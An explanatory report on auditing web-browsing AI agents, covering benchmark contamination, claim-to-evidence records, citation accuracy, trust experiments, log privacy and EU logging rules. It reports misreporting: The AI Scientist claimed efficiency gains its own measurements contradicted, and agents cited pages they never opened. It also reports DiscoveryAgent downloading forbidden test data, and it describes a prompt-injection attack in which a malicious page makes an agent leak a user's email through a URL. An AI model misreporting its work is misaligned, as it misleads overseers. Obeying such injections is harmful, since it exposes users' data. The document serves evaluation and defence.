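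A match in the log shows that the agent retrieved the page, but not that the page helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent scored over 10 percentage points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and another scored 20 points higher, but the contaminated questions might have been easier. To check this, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran those questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

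The effect on the whole benchmark is small. If the 15% means percentage points, the score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall by about half a point (0.15 × 3.4%). Han and colleagues argue that small differences matter on a benchmark like this, where one OpenAI model beat another by only 2.2 points, but half a point would not close that gap.

Hugging Face may not be the only source of leaks. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Some of the excluded pages may have repeated the test questions, but others may have been legitimate newer sources.

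### Why an address is weak evidence

An agent can find a benchmark's web page without finding the answer, or find the answer on a site nobody associates with the benchmark. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of leakage to separate these cases. At the lowest, the search results include an address that suggests a benchmark or exam site. At the next, the agent retrieves the wording or source of the question. At the highest, it retrieves both the question and the answer.

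Researchers tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose execution traces outsiders can inspect, on six sets of medical questions. The agent retrieved the answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, but for less than 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA.

Suspicious addresses did not reliably show whether the agent had benefited. On two of the six sets, it did worse on questions with such an address than on the others. It did benefit when it retrieved the actual answer. On MedQA, its provisional answer was right 8% of the time just before retrieval and 90% just after. Part of that increase arose because the researchers counted steps without a provisional answer as wrong.

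The medical study's main claim is that contamination can raise scores by up to 4% on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 without a suspicious address (20.8%). But the agent retrieved the answer to only three of the 149 questions. Marking all three wrong would lower its score by 2 points, so the 4% probably overstates the effect of contamination.

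An agent can visit pages that contain benchmark answers and gain little from them. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited at least one page with both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could have answered nearly all of those questions anyway.

### Reading whole transcripts

Searching for known addresses won't find a leak on an unexpected site. Researchers can instead have a language model read the execution traces and flag suspicious behaviour. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues did this for part of a large comparison of agents in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), using a tool called Docent to check 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks against written criteria. One criterion covered agents that succeeded by relying on leaked answers, for example by copying an answer from a dataset page.

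The review found eight such cases on AssistantBench, which tests agents on everyday web research. The agents had found the answers on Hugging Face or in papers on arXiv, where researchers post their work. Kapoor and colleagues present the cases as a finding about behaviour and give no corrected score alongside them.

The true number of cases may be higher than eight, because the researchers didn't measure how many the tool missed. Finding those would have meant reading long transcripts that it hadn't flagged. They did check samples of flagged transcripts by hand and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, but those checks covered other criteria, such as whether the agent had followed instructions.

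Kapoor and colleagues used the same method to find a worse leak in TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The benchmark's official software gave the model worked examples to learn from, and some came from the test itself. The researchers found this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they discarded every result from that software. The examples were in the model's instructions, not on a web page, so a navigation log would not have shown them and finding them took the full execution trace.

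### Anthropic's corrections to Claude Opus 4.6

On 6 March 2026, a month after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's two scores on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. It recorded the correction in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026), and made it because an improved check had flagged "unintended solutions" that the original check missed.

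| Configuration | New cases | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 3 | Marked all three wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the questions again; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |

The changelog doesn't describe what revealed these cases, but the system card explains how the company checked the Humanity's Last Exam results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flagged any in which Opus 4.6 seemed to have retrieved an answer from a page discussing the exam. Staff reviewed the flagged transcripts and marked the confirmed cases wrong. Here too, the first check missed some cases, and a later version found three more, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

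These corrections are tiny, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But they are incomplete, because Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. They also make comparisons between companies slightly unfair, because a company that searches its logs for leaks lowers its own score relative to competitors that don't.

### Three ways to correct a score

Suppose an agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the log shows that six of the correct answers came after it visited a page containing the answer key.

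| Treatment of the six answers | Score | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them in | 70/100 = 70% | The agent would have got all six right without the key |
| Count them as wrong | 64/100 = 64% | It would have got all six wrong |
| Exclude them | 64/94 ≈ 68% | It would have got them right about as often as the rest |

Counting the answers as wrong is simple and removes any reward for finding the answer key, but it can badly understate a capable agent's ability. If the medical study had done this, Gemini's score would have fallen from 99% to about 40%, although Gemini scored 97% without web access.

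Excluding these questions avoids that penalty but creates other problems. Agents may search longer on hard questions and so be more likely to find the key, in which case exclusion removes hard questions and makes the agent look better than it is. Excluding only correct answers creates the opposite bias. If the agent also visited the key for two questions it got wrong, excluding those too gives 64 of 92, or about 70%. Two agents may also find the key for different questions, so the evaluator should compare them only on questions for which neither did.

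The best correction is to block the page and rerun the six questions, as Anthropic did with its 11, because the score then rests on a measurement instead of an assumption. If the agent gets four of the six right, its score is 68 of 100. Other corrections would have changed Anthropic's score. Going by its published percentages, counting all 11 answers as wrong would have given 85.9%, and excluding them 86.7%, compared with the 86.6% it reported.

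As with other replays, one rerun per question is not enough. An agent that normally solves three in four such questions would fail about three of 11 reruns by chance, and three failed in Anthropic's test.

### Right decisions without the evidence

An agent can also get a correct answer without finding the answer key or the evidence. *PATHWAYS* (Arman, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this failure, with 250 tasks on simulated websites. The agent either decides on refunds for an online shop or moderates a Reddit forum. The first page often suggests the wrong decision, and the decisive evidence is on another page. For example, a customer with many past refunds may look like a fraudster until the agent opens the internal order notes and learns that the shop made a mistake.

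The benchmark scores each run on investigation, reasoning and decision. The investigation score requires the agent to open and interact with at least one of the pages that hold the necessary evidence. The reasoning score is the share of required facts that appear in the agent's written reasoning. The decision score compares the agent's final action with the best one and gives some credit for acceptable alternatives. "Proven success" is the product of the three scores, so it is zero if any stage fails completely.

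| Tasks | Model | Investigation | Reasoning | Decision | Proven success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop | Gemini | 36.9% | 64.2% | 56.6% | 13.4% |
| Shop | GPT-4o | 29.8% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 11.9% |
| Shop | Qwen-235B | 39.0% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 15.1% |
| Reddit | Gemini | 34.8% | 69.5% | 35.4% | 8.6% |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 59.4% | 44.4% | 10.5% |
| Reddit | Qwen-235B | 16.5% | 66.5% | 41.7% | 4.6% |

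In the shop tasks, GPT-4o scored 64.6% for its decisions but opened a page with the necessary evidence in only 29.8% of cases, so many of its good decisions can't have been based on that evidence. Arman and colleagues found that agents usually reached the right part of the site but often failed to find the decisive information there. Agents also wrote confident explanations citing notes and histories that, according to the log, they had never opened.

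In all six rows, the published proven success figure equals the product of the three averages. This matches the average of the individual task scores only if success at one stage is unrelated to success at the others. If the same runs tended to succeed at all three stages, the true figure would be higher. The reasoning scores are also hard to interpret, because an agent can get credit for stating a fact it guessed. The models are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so the rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

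Telling agents where to look helped them find the evidence but not use it. In the shop tasks, hints raised Gemini's investigation score from 37.5% to 75.4% but lowered its decision score from 55.7% to 39.7%. Scores for GPT-4o and Qwen-235B changed in the same directions. With step-by-step instructions, all three agents opened the right pages every time, but their decision scores dropped to about 10%. Arman and colleagues suggest that the agents focused too much on following the procedure. They may also have run out of steps, since agents often failed to finish the shop tasks even without instructions.

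### Blocked sites and fixed collections

Evaluators can also try to prevent contamination rather than look for it afterwards. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy published in August, classifies contamination by the safeguard it defeats, and each of the main safeguards has a gap.

The easiest safeguard is a list of blocked sites. Anthropic applied one to its search and fetch tools for Humanity's Last Exam and published the list. But a blocklist covers only known copies of a benchmark, and Anthropic had to extend its BrowseComp list after new leaks came to light. Blocking an entire site also removes legitimate sources, such as the documentation and research data on Hugging Face.

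Restricting agents to curated sources doesn't reliably prevent leakage either. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the answers to the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, which is built from PubMed articles.

Researchers can also replace the live web with the same fixed collection of documents for every agent. Chen (2026) favours this partly because commercial search tools don't disclose how they choose results and may change over time. Searching the same documents with a better method doubled some agents' accuracy. With a fixed collection, researchers can tell whether an improvement came from the agent or from the search tool, and can repeat the test later.

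Benchmarks that use a fixed collection of pages are less realistic because those pages don't time out or change. Whoever assembles the collection also has to keep the test answers out of it.

Neither method stops a model from answering from memory. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that three models solved many BrowseComp questions after very few searches, which suggests that they were confirming answers they already knew. The same models searched far more on *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer benchmark designed to test for this. A short log is only weak evidence that a model relied on memory, because an easy question also takes few searches. Using recent questions is a better safeguard, but the benchmark must then be replaced regularly, and scores from different years are hard to compare.

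Log review works on the live web and can catch leaks nobody anticipated, so it is worth doing even when the harness blocks known copies. But it requires the log, and an outsider can't search the encrypted text of Claude's search results for a leaked answer. Han and colleagues released their complete logs for auditing, but warn that shared logs can spread benchmark data to new places on the web. Evaluators can reduce that risk by removing the questions and answers from the public version and giving the full logs only to people who agree not to repost them.

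## Reviewing an answer claim by claim, and the effect on trust

Unlike benchmark questions, most questions people put to agents have no answer key, so someone checking the ferry answer has to compare each of its claims with the evidence the agent had. The execution trace holds much of that evidence, arranged in the order the agent worked.

That order is inconvenient for a reviewer, who usually starts from a claim and wants to know which passage supports it and how the agent found it. The relevant entry may be hundreds of lines before the answer, among searches that found nothing useful. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that reviewers of a flat record have to rebuild these connections by hand, and that the work grows with the length of the session.

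*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI agent that runs experiments and writes papers, had the task of reducing the computation needed for training. The agent reported "improved training efficiency", although its method had used 23% more computation and 18% more time. Outside evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to work out what had happened, because nothing in the record connected the claim to the measurements that contradicted it.

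### From the answer back to the pages

To build a claim-centred record, a person or program splits the answer into claims that could be true or false separately. They attach to each claim the passages the agent received and the events that fetched them, and mark whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A reviewer can then follow the links from any claim back to its passages and events.

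The ferry answer, "suspended until March", contains two claims and cites P1 and P4 for both. Suppose, as before, that P4 reads "suspended until further notice, next update in March", and the search extract from P1 reads "winter sailings daily at 8:00 and 16:00".

| Claim | Cited page | Passage the agent received | Mark | Events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ferry is suspended | P4, notice | "suspended until further notice" | Supports | Opened at e3 through a link in the blog |
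| The ferry is suspended | P1, timetable | "winter sailings daily" | Contradicts | Extract at e1; page timed out at e4 |
| The suspension ends in March | P4, notice | "next update in March" | Neither | Opened at e3 through a link in the blog |
| The suspension ends in March | P1, timetable | Nothing about an end date | Neither | Extract at e1; page timed out at e4 |

The reviewer can see at once that neither page gives March as the end of the suspension. The claim that the ferry is suspended has some support, but only from the anonymous notice. The only text from the ferry company suggests that it isn't suspended, and the answer doesn't mention the conflict.

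A program can't fill in the marks by matching words, because "March" appears in both the notice and the answer but refers to different things. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) addresses the same problem for numbers in papers written by research agents. An agent may leave thousands of result entries, many with the same value for different quantities, so finding a paper's number somewhere in the results doesn't show that the paper reports it correctly. The study's checker uses the records agents already produce, and the researchers validated it against blinded human labels.

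The table covers only cited pages, so the reviewer still needs the full log to see that the agent ignored the newspaper, and a replay to find out whether the notice influenced the answer.

### LEDGER

Kim and colleagues built a system that turns sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, into records centred on claims. It runs alongside the agent, copies the transcript unchanged and organises it into three layers.

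| Layer | Contents | What it might hold for the ferry run | How the system builds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace Records | Messages, tool calls and results, linked to the transcript | The request for P4 and the text that came back | Fixed rules |
| Evidence Nodes | Related records grouped into one piece of work, and objects such as files or plots | Event e3 and the captured notice | A model's reading of the records |
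| Workflow Nodes | Phases of the task, such as inspecting, validating or claiming | "Look for a service notice" | A model's reading of the records |

Six types of link connect these nodes, including "uses", "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". None represents contradiction, so there would be no obvious way to record that the timetable extract conflicts with the answer.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on two sessions. In one, the agent analysed hourly air-quality data. Its first script failed because optional software was missing, and the graph linked that failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the plot supporting the reported finding.

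In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. In its closing message, it reported one passing test run. The graph showed that it had tested the main behaviour in an earlier run. It had then checked how the library's existing path-finding functions treat points that aren't in the network, added a safeguard to its own function and tested the safeguard separately. A reviewer could therefore see which test covered which behaviour, which the closing message didn't explain.

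These examples show that the method can produce a readable record, but not that it helps reviewers find more errors. The paper includes no user study, and neither task involved web browsing. A model assigns the "supports" links, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong or may change if the model rebuilds the graph. They therefore keep the original records one click away, and they suggest building the same graph repeatedly to measure how stable it is.

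### Four proposed measures

Rasheed and colleagues want to measure how easy an answer is to audit. Their graph links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims, with relations that include "supports" and "contradicts". They propose four measures:

coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims

soundness = citations whose source backs the claim ÷ all citations

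contradiction transparency = conflicts the system reports ÷ conflicts among its sources

audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to check one claim

To check soundness, a program scores how strongly the source implies the claim, from 0 to 1. The citation passes if the score exceeds a threshold chosen for the field.

Rasheed and colleagues don't define when a path is complete. If an unbroken chain of links is enough, the ferry answer has full coverage (2/2), because both claims lead back to text the agent received. An evaluator who measured only coverage would miss that soundness is 1/4, since only one of the four citations in the table backs its claim, and that contradiction transparency is 0/1.

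Contradiction transparency is the hardest of these to measure because an evaluator has to find all the conflicts before counting how many the answer reported. An evaluator who misses the conflict between P1 and P4 would not mark the answer down for leaving it out.

Audit effort is the most useful measure for deciding whether a record is worth building. Rasheed and colleagues say checking an answer should take far less effort than producing it. Taken literally, that is impossible for the ferry answer, because the agent produced it in 41 seconds. Elsewhere they compare checking an answer with redoing the work, which is a fairer test.

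The paper proposes all of this but reports no implementation or experiment. It works through one illustrative example, a question about whether retrieving documents makes a model more accurate. It answers the objection that such graphs add too much overhead by saying that automated checks take milliseconds per claim, but it gives no measurements. Checking the structure of a graph may be that fast, but judging whether a web page supports a claim usually requires a call to a model.

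### How often cited pages fail to support the claims

Two studies have measured something close to soundness on real systems. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search and research systems in August 2025. They split each answer into statements and built two grids, each with a row per statement and a column per source. The first grid marks the sources each statement cites, and the second marks the sources that a model judged to support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that also appear in the support grid, so the ferry answer would again score 1/4.

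| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citation accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

These figures are rough at best. The judge's decisions about whether a source supported a statement correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62). About 15% of the source pages wouldn't load, and the researchers left them out, so a statement that relied on one of those pages could count as unsupported. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, but the table's figure is ten points higher.

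Perplexity's 58% citation accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the finding that 97.5% of its relevant statements lack support, because a statement with an accurate citation has, by definition, a source that supports it. Both figures could be right only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

DeepTRACE also tests for one-sided answers, which a claim-by-claim check can miss because every claim in them could be fully supported. On 168 debate questions, between 55% and 95% of the answers from the systems in the table gave arguments for one side only.

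The later study, by Onweller and colleagues, tested newer models and found the same gap between relevance and support. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 81% to 96% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support and GPT-5 Mini the lowest.

A failed citation in this study doesn't necessarily mean a false claim. The judge also failed citations when the page lacked the fact or the evidence was uncertain. The software applied each citation to the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a citation could fail because of a sentence it was never meant to cover. The researchers also fetched the pages after the runs, so a citation could fail because the page had since changed, even if the agent had read it correctly. Capturing each page when the agent visited it would prevent this last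 kind of failure.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations that support the claim | Claude Opus 4.6: citations that support the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points. Onweller and colleagues plausibly attribute it to information overload, but an agent that searches more may also write longer answers with more specific claims, which are harder to support. GPT-5.4's 16.7% is probably not typical, because the same model scored 47.7% in the main test, where the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls.

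Rasheed and colleagues attribute such failures to the way many search systems rank pages, which is by how similar their wording is to the query. A search for the suspended ferry can therefore return a page saying the ferry is running. This explains why wrong pages reach the agent, but not why it cites them, since the model reads the text before it writes. The two studies disagree too much, and depend too heavily on model judges, to give a reliable failure rate, but they do suggest that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for a claim.

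### Automated reviewers

If people don't have time to read traces, another agent can. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code. Separate "audit agents" can search these records, trace a claim to the analysis behind it and rerun that analysis.

The researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different sets of alterations. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 without it. F1 is high only if the auditor catches most of the altered claims and rarely flags the others.

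The score without the trace looks worse than guessing, because an auditor that flagged all 50 claims would get 0.667. The auditor probably scored so low because it flagged very few claims when it had nothing to check them against. The score of 0.965 is still far above what indiscriminate flagging could achieve.

The layout of the trace also mattered. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on reports from two other research agents, whose records were less organised, and the auditors did worse. In one report, the researchers had raised a figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the data summary only pointed to the file containing the true value. In another, they had deleted a warning about reusing test data, and all three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. These results are good reason to link claims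 to evidence in advance, at least when the reviewer is a model.

But the test was favourable to the auditor, who only had to find where each alteration made the report disagree with the trace. If the ferry agent reads a false notice and reports it accurately, the answer and the trace agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

Rasheed and colleagues raise this objection to automated reviewers in general. A reviewing agent often has the same evidence as the agent that wrote the report, so it confirms that the report is consistent but misses earlier mistakes. A reviewer of the ferry run would have the notice but not the full newspaper article, so it could only confirm that the notice says "suspended". If it uses the same model as the ferry agent, it may also mistake the date of the next update for the end of the suspension. If the travel blog contains an injected instruction, the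 reviewer will read that too.

Using a different model for the review may help with the misreading, but the reviewer still has to run its own searches or fetch the timetable again to get new evidence about the ferry.

The objection is less serious for mistakes that leave signs in the trace. In a separate project on proteins, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data it was supposed to avoid, and identified the round when this happened. Nobody had planted that error. The researchers went back to the last clean checkpoint, blocked the download and continued.

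### More trust and better-placed trust

Trust in an agent's answers is better placed when people trust sound answers more and unsound answers less. A common argument for showing people the agent's path is that they will trust its answers more, but that is desirable only if the answers deserve it.

Suppose readers rate their trust in two ferry answers on a scale from 1 to 7. One answer relies on the ferry company's notice, and the other on the table above. Without the trail, readers give both answers 4.3. If showing the trail raises both ratings to 4.8, readers now trust the bad answer more. If it raises the sound answer to 4.8 and lowers the bad one to 3.5, the trail has helped readers tell them apart.

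Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 adults in the United States. Participants read AI-generated answers that the researchers had collected from Google in January 2024. The answers addressed nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Everyone saw the same wording, but only some participants saw reference links.

References raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. The effect is small, less than a tenth of the usual spread in ratings, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Participants who were given references also spent about six seconds longer on each question, so some may have looked at the sources.

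Li and Aral then replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust changed by −0.021, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and participants did not click significantly more or spend significantly longer on these answers. This suggests that references made people more trusting without helping them notice a bad one. Because the other links still worked, the result doesn't show that people would overlook an answer whose references were all bad.

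Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found a similar pattern when they showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but checking may not have caused this, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it.

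Li and Aral also tested something closer to a claim-by-claim record. They highlighted statements in green where there was a valid source and in orange where they had found conflicting evidence online. Highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.157 points compared with the same answers without it. Participants trusted answers with only orange highlights 0.338 points less than answers with both colours.

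Lower trust may be appropriate for an answer with disputed claims. But leaving out the green marks didn't change the evidence for the answer, so that difference in trust was a response to the display. Participants also spent about five seconds less on highlighted answers, which suggests the colours didn't encourage them to read more carefully. The experiment measured trust in whole answers, so it can't show whether people distrusted the orange statements in particular.

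### Whether people catch more errors with a trace

Both experiments tested the effect of what people see next to an answer, but neither showed them a trace. Counting the errors people find would be a more direct test of whether a trace helps than trust ratings are.

Queen and colleagues did this on a very small scale. They planted errors in a research paper about one of their system's projects and gave eight people an hour to review it. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the saved trace and an audit agent they could question about it.

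| Result | Paper and code | Paper, code, trace and audit agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, and it concerns errors found rather than confidence. But each group had four people, so one or two skilled reviewers could account for much of it. The reports that matched no planted error may still have been correct, because the paper may have had other faults.

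The study also can't separate the effect of the trace from that of the audit agent, since the same four people had both. They may hardly have read the trace themselves. One participant did correct the audit agent. It had reported a numerical error, but withdrew the claim when the participant pointed to a figure in the paper.

This is weak evidence for showing traces to the users of browsing agents. The participants had an hour to review a scientific paper, while someone asking about a ferry will probably spend a minute on the answer. To find out whether the trace itself helps, researchers would need to add a group with the trace but no audit agent. They would also need some answers without errors, because a trace that made people suspicious of everything would also help them catch more mistakes.

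## Who may see the log, and what the law requires

A trace can help a reviewer find errors only if the operator shares it. Five parties might ask for the log of the ferry run: the user who asked the question, a researcher, an auditor appointed to check the service, a regulator and the public. The table lists what each would need to determine whether the record is true and complete, whether the pages support the answer, and whether something diverted the agent.

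| Who | True and complete record? | Do the pages support the answer? | Was the agent diverted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Number of entries and last hash, to compare with a witness's copy | Addresses, failed requests and the passage behind each claim | Referring pages and link text |
| Researcher | Harness versions and known gaps, over many runs | Claims and passages, without user identities | Page captures and the portions passed to the model, without user identities |
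| Appointed auditor | The whole log and an independent second record | All page captures and the portions passed to the model | The execution trace and the means to replay the run |
| Regulator | As for the auditor, in runs under investigation | As for the auditor | As for the auditor |
| Public | Published hashes and the auditor's findings | Error rates over many runs | Incident reports without private addresses |

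The user has the strongest claim to the log but needs only a few lines of it. For the ferry answer, those lines would show that the timetable page timed out and that the anonymous notice came from a link in a travel blog.

Researchers who want to know how often something happens need logs from many runs, with names removed. An appointed auditor needs everything about a few runs and can promise to keep it confidential, which also reduces the risk that a competitor trains on the logs. A regulator seldom has to read the logs of ordinary runs, but it needs the power to demand a log and a rule that stops the operator from deleting it first.

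### What a list of addresses gives away

A URL can contain private data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious page tricks an agent into requesting a URL with, for example, the user's email address added to the end. The attacker can then read the email address in the website's visitor log. The agent's navigation log would contain the same URL, so anyone who received a copy of that log would also get the email address.

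OpenAI's defence uses an index of public web pages, built by a crawler that cannot access users' conversations. The agent can open an address automatically if it is in the index, because a public address is much less likely to include one user's data. Otherwise, the agent has to try another website, or the user sees a warning.

An operator could use such an index to prepare a log for release, showing the indexed addresses and hiding the rest. OpenAI doesn't propose this, and it would make leaks harder for an auditor to investigate, because the hidden addresses would include any that carried stolen data.

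Addresses that are harmless on their own can also reveal the user's question when read together. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an internet provider could infer from the encrypted traffic of an agent running on a user's own computer. The provider sees the websites' domain names, the visit times and the amount of data, but not full addresses, search queries or page text.

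The attacker first runs an agent on other questions and records which sites it visits. The attacker then gives a language model five of these questions with their lists of sites, along with the victim's list, and asks it to reconstruct the victim's question.

The main test used GPT-Researcher, an open research agent that visited about 70 domains per question. The researchers reconstructed 20 questions, and GPT-4 rated each reconstruction from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the original.

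| What the attacker saw | Same task | Same kind of source | Same meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain names | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 |
| All full addresses | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.620 |
| 80% of full addresses | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.635 |
| 60% of full addresses | 0.820 | 0.755 | 0.585 |

Jeong and colleagues say the attacker recovered over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in the questions. This figure comes from average ratings and is not the share of questions recovered. A reconstruction can get a high rating for its task and still miss the details. In the paper's example, a question comparing digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain was reconstructed as one about work visas across southern Europe.

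The last two rows matter most for releasing logs. Hiding 40% of the addresses made little difference, although with only 20 questions the smaller gaps in the table may be chance. A navigation log also includes the search queries, so someone who holds one has more information than this attacker had. Deleting the queries before release would not hide what the user asked, because the attacker succeeded without them.

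In a second experiment, on personal traits, the researchers created 50 fictional people with 32 listed traits each and had an agent research 21 to 35 questions per person over a simulated week. For most of the 35 people in the final test, a model inferred about 12 to 14 traits with a similarity score above 0.7, and the most it inferred for anyone was 19. After three sessions instead of seven, it typically inferred 6 to 10.

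The average score was 0.98 for health insurance, 0.88 for employment status and between 0.73 and 0.77 for religion. These figures probably exaggerate the risk to real users. The researchers wrote five of each person's traits into the questions, some of them explicitly. A trait that most people share is also easy to guess. If nearly everyone in the set has health insurance, a model that always answers "insured" will score close to 1.

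One defence in the study, having the agent research invented questions (decoys) alongside the real one, could make a log harder to audit. It lowered the same-task rating from 0.770 to 0.610 with one decoy and to 0.565 with five. Unless the operator's private log labelled the decoys, an auditor of the ferry run would have to separate its five events from research on unrelated subjects. Visiting fewer sites is better for auditors. Jeong and colleagues found that reports kept almost the same quality rating with a tenth of the domains (8.54 against 8.55), which means that many of the visits exposed the user and added little to the report.

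### Hiding part of an entry

If the ferry timetable's address had ended in the user's booking number, the operator could redact the number, replace it with a fingerprint, or use selective disclosure, which reveals some fields of an entry and hides others.

Redaction removes sensitive values from the log. The logging package halo-record does this automatically. According to Help Net Security, it stores hashes of a tool's inputs instead of the raw inputs, along with a summary from which it removes text that matches common formats for secrets and personal data. Such matching can find an email address, but it won't flag a visit to a page about a rare disease as private. The operator has to redact an entry before hashing it, because redacting it later changes the hash, and an auditor can't tell that change from tampering.

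A fingerprint, or hash, of an address preserves a little more information. An auditor who suspects that the agent opened P4 can hash its address and look for a match in the log, but so can anyone else who has the log. A computer that hashes ten million values a second can try a billion public addresses in 100 seconds. If only a six-digit booking number in the address is unknown, it can try every possible number in a tenth of a second.

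Selective disclosure prevents this guessing by adding a random number to each field before hashing it:

f = H(r, v)

Here v is the value, such as P4's address, r is a long random number that differs for every field, and f is the fingerprint in the log. Nobody can test guesses for v without knowing r. To reveal the address, the operator sends the auditor v and r, and the auditor recomputes f and compares it with the log. The other fields stay hidden, and the hash chain still passes the check because it covers only the fingerprints.

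| Method | What an auditor can still check | What the audit loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redaction | That the agent made a request, and when | Which page it requested, and so whether the page supports the answer |
| Plain fingerprint | Whether a particular known address is in the log | Any page the auditor doesn't think of testing |
| Selective disclosure | The fields the operator reveals | Everything the operator keeps hidden |

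If the operator alone chooses which fields to reveal under selective disclosure, it can leave out information the auditor needs. For e3, the operator could reveal P4's address and the successful status but hide the referring page. The auditor would then know that the notice loaded, but not that the agent had found it through a travel blog. The operator and the auditor should therefore agree before the run which fields the operator must reveal.

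### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

People with permission to see a log can't read it once the operator has deleted it. Three articles of the EU's AI Act cover recording and keeping logs, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Providers, which develop a system or market it under their own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
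| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, which use the system in their work | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can change it. The words "under their control" matter for browsing agents because, when searches run on a provider's servers, the deployer controls only the copy of the record that the provider returned.

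Under Article 12, the logs must record events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release, and let deployers watch how it operates. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A high-risk browsing agent might therefore comply without recording the referring page for each request.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

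Six months is far longer than Google Cloud's limit of three days for reliability logs, or Cloudflare's three or seven days for agent traces.

Most general question-answering agents fall outside these articles because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. The listed purposes include selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and grading students, but not answering whatever a user asks. The operator of the ferry agent therefore has no duty under Articles 19 and 26 to keep events e1 to e5, even if the wrong answer leaves someone stranded.

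The Act can also cover the same agent when it is given a different job. An employer that has it rank applicants, as SPLX did with the Atlas browser, is using it for a purpose the Act lists. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a general system for such a use takes on the provider's duties. It would have to guarantee automatic logging even if the searches ran on another company's servers.

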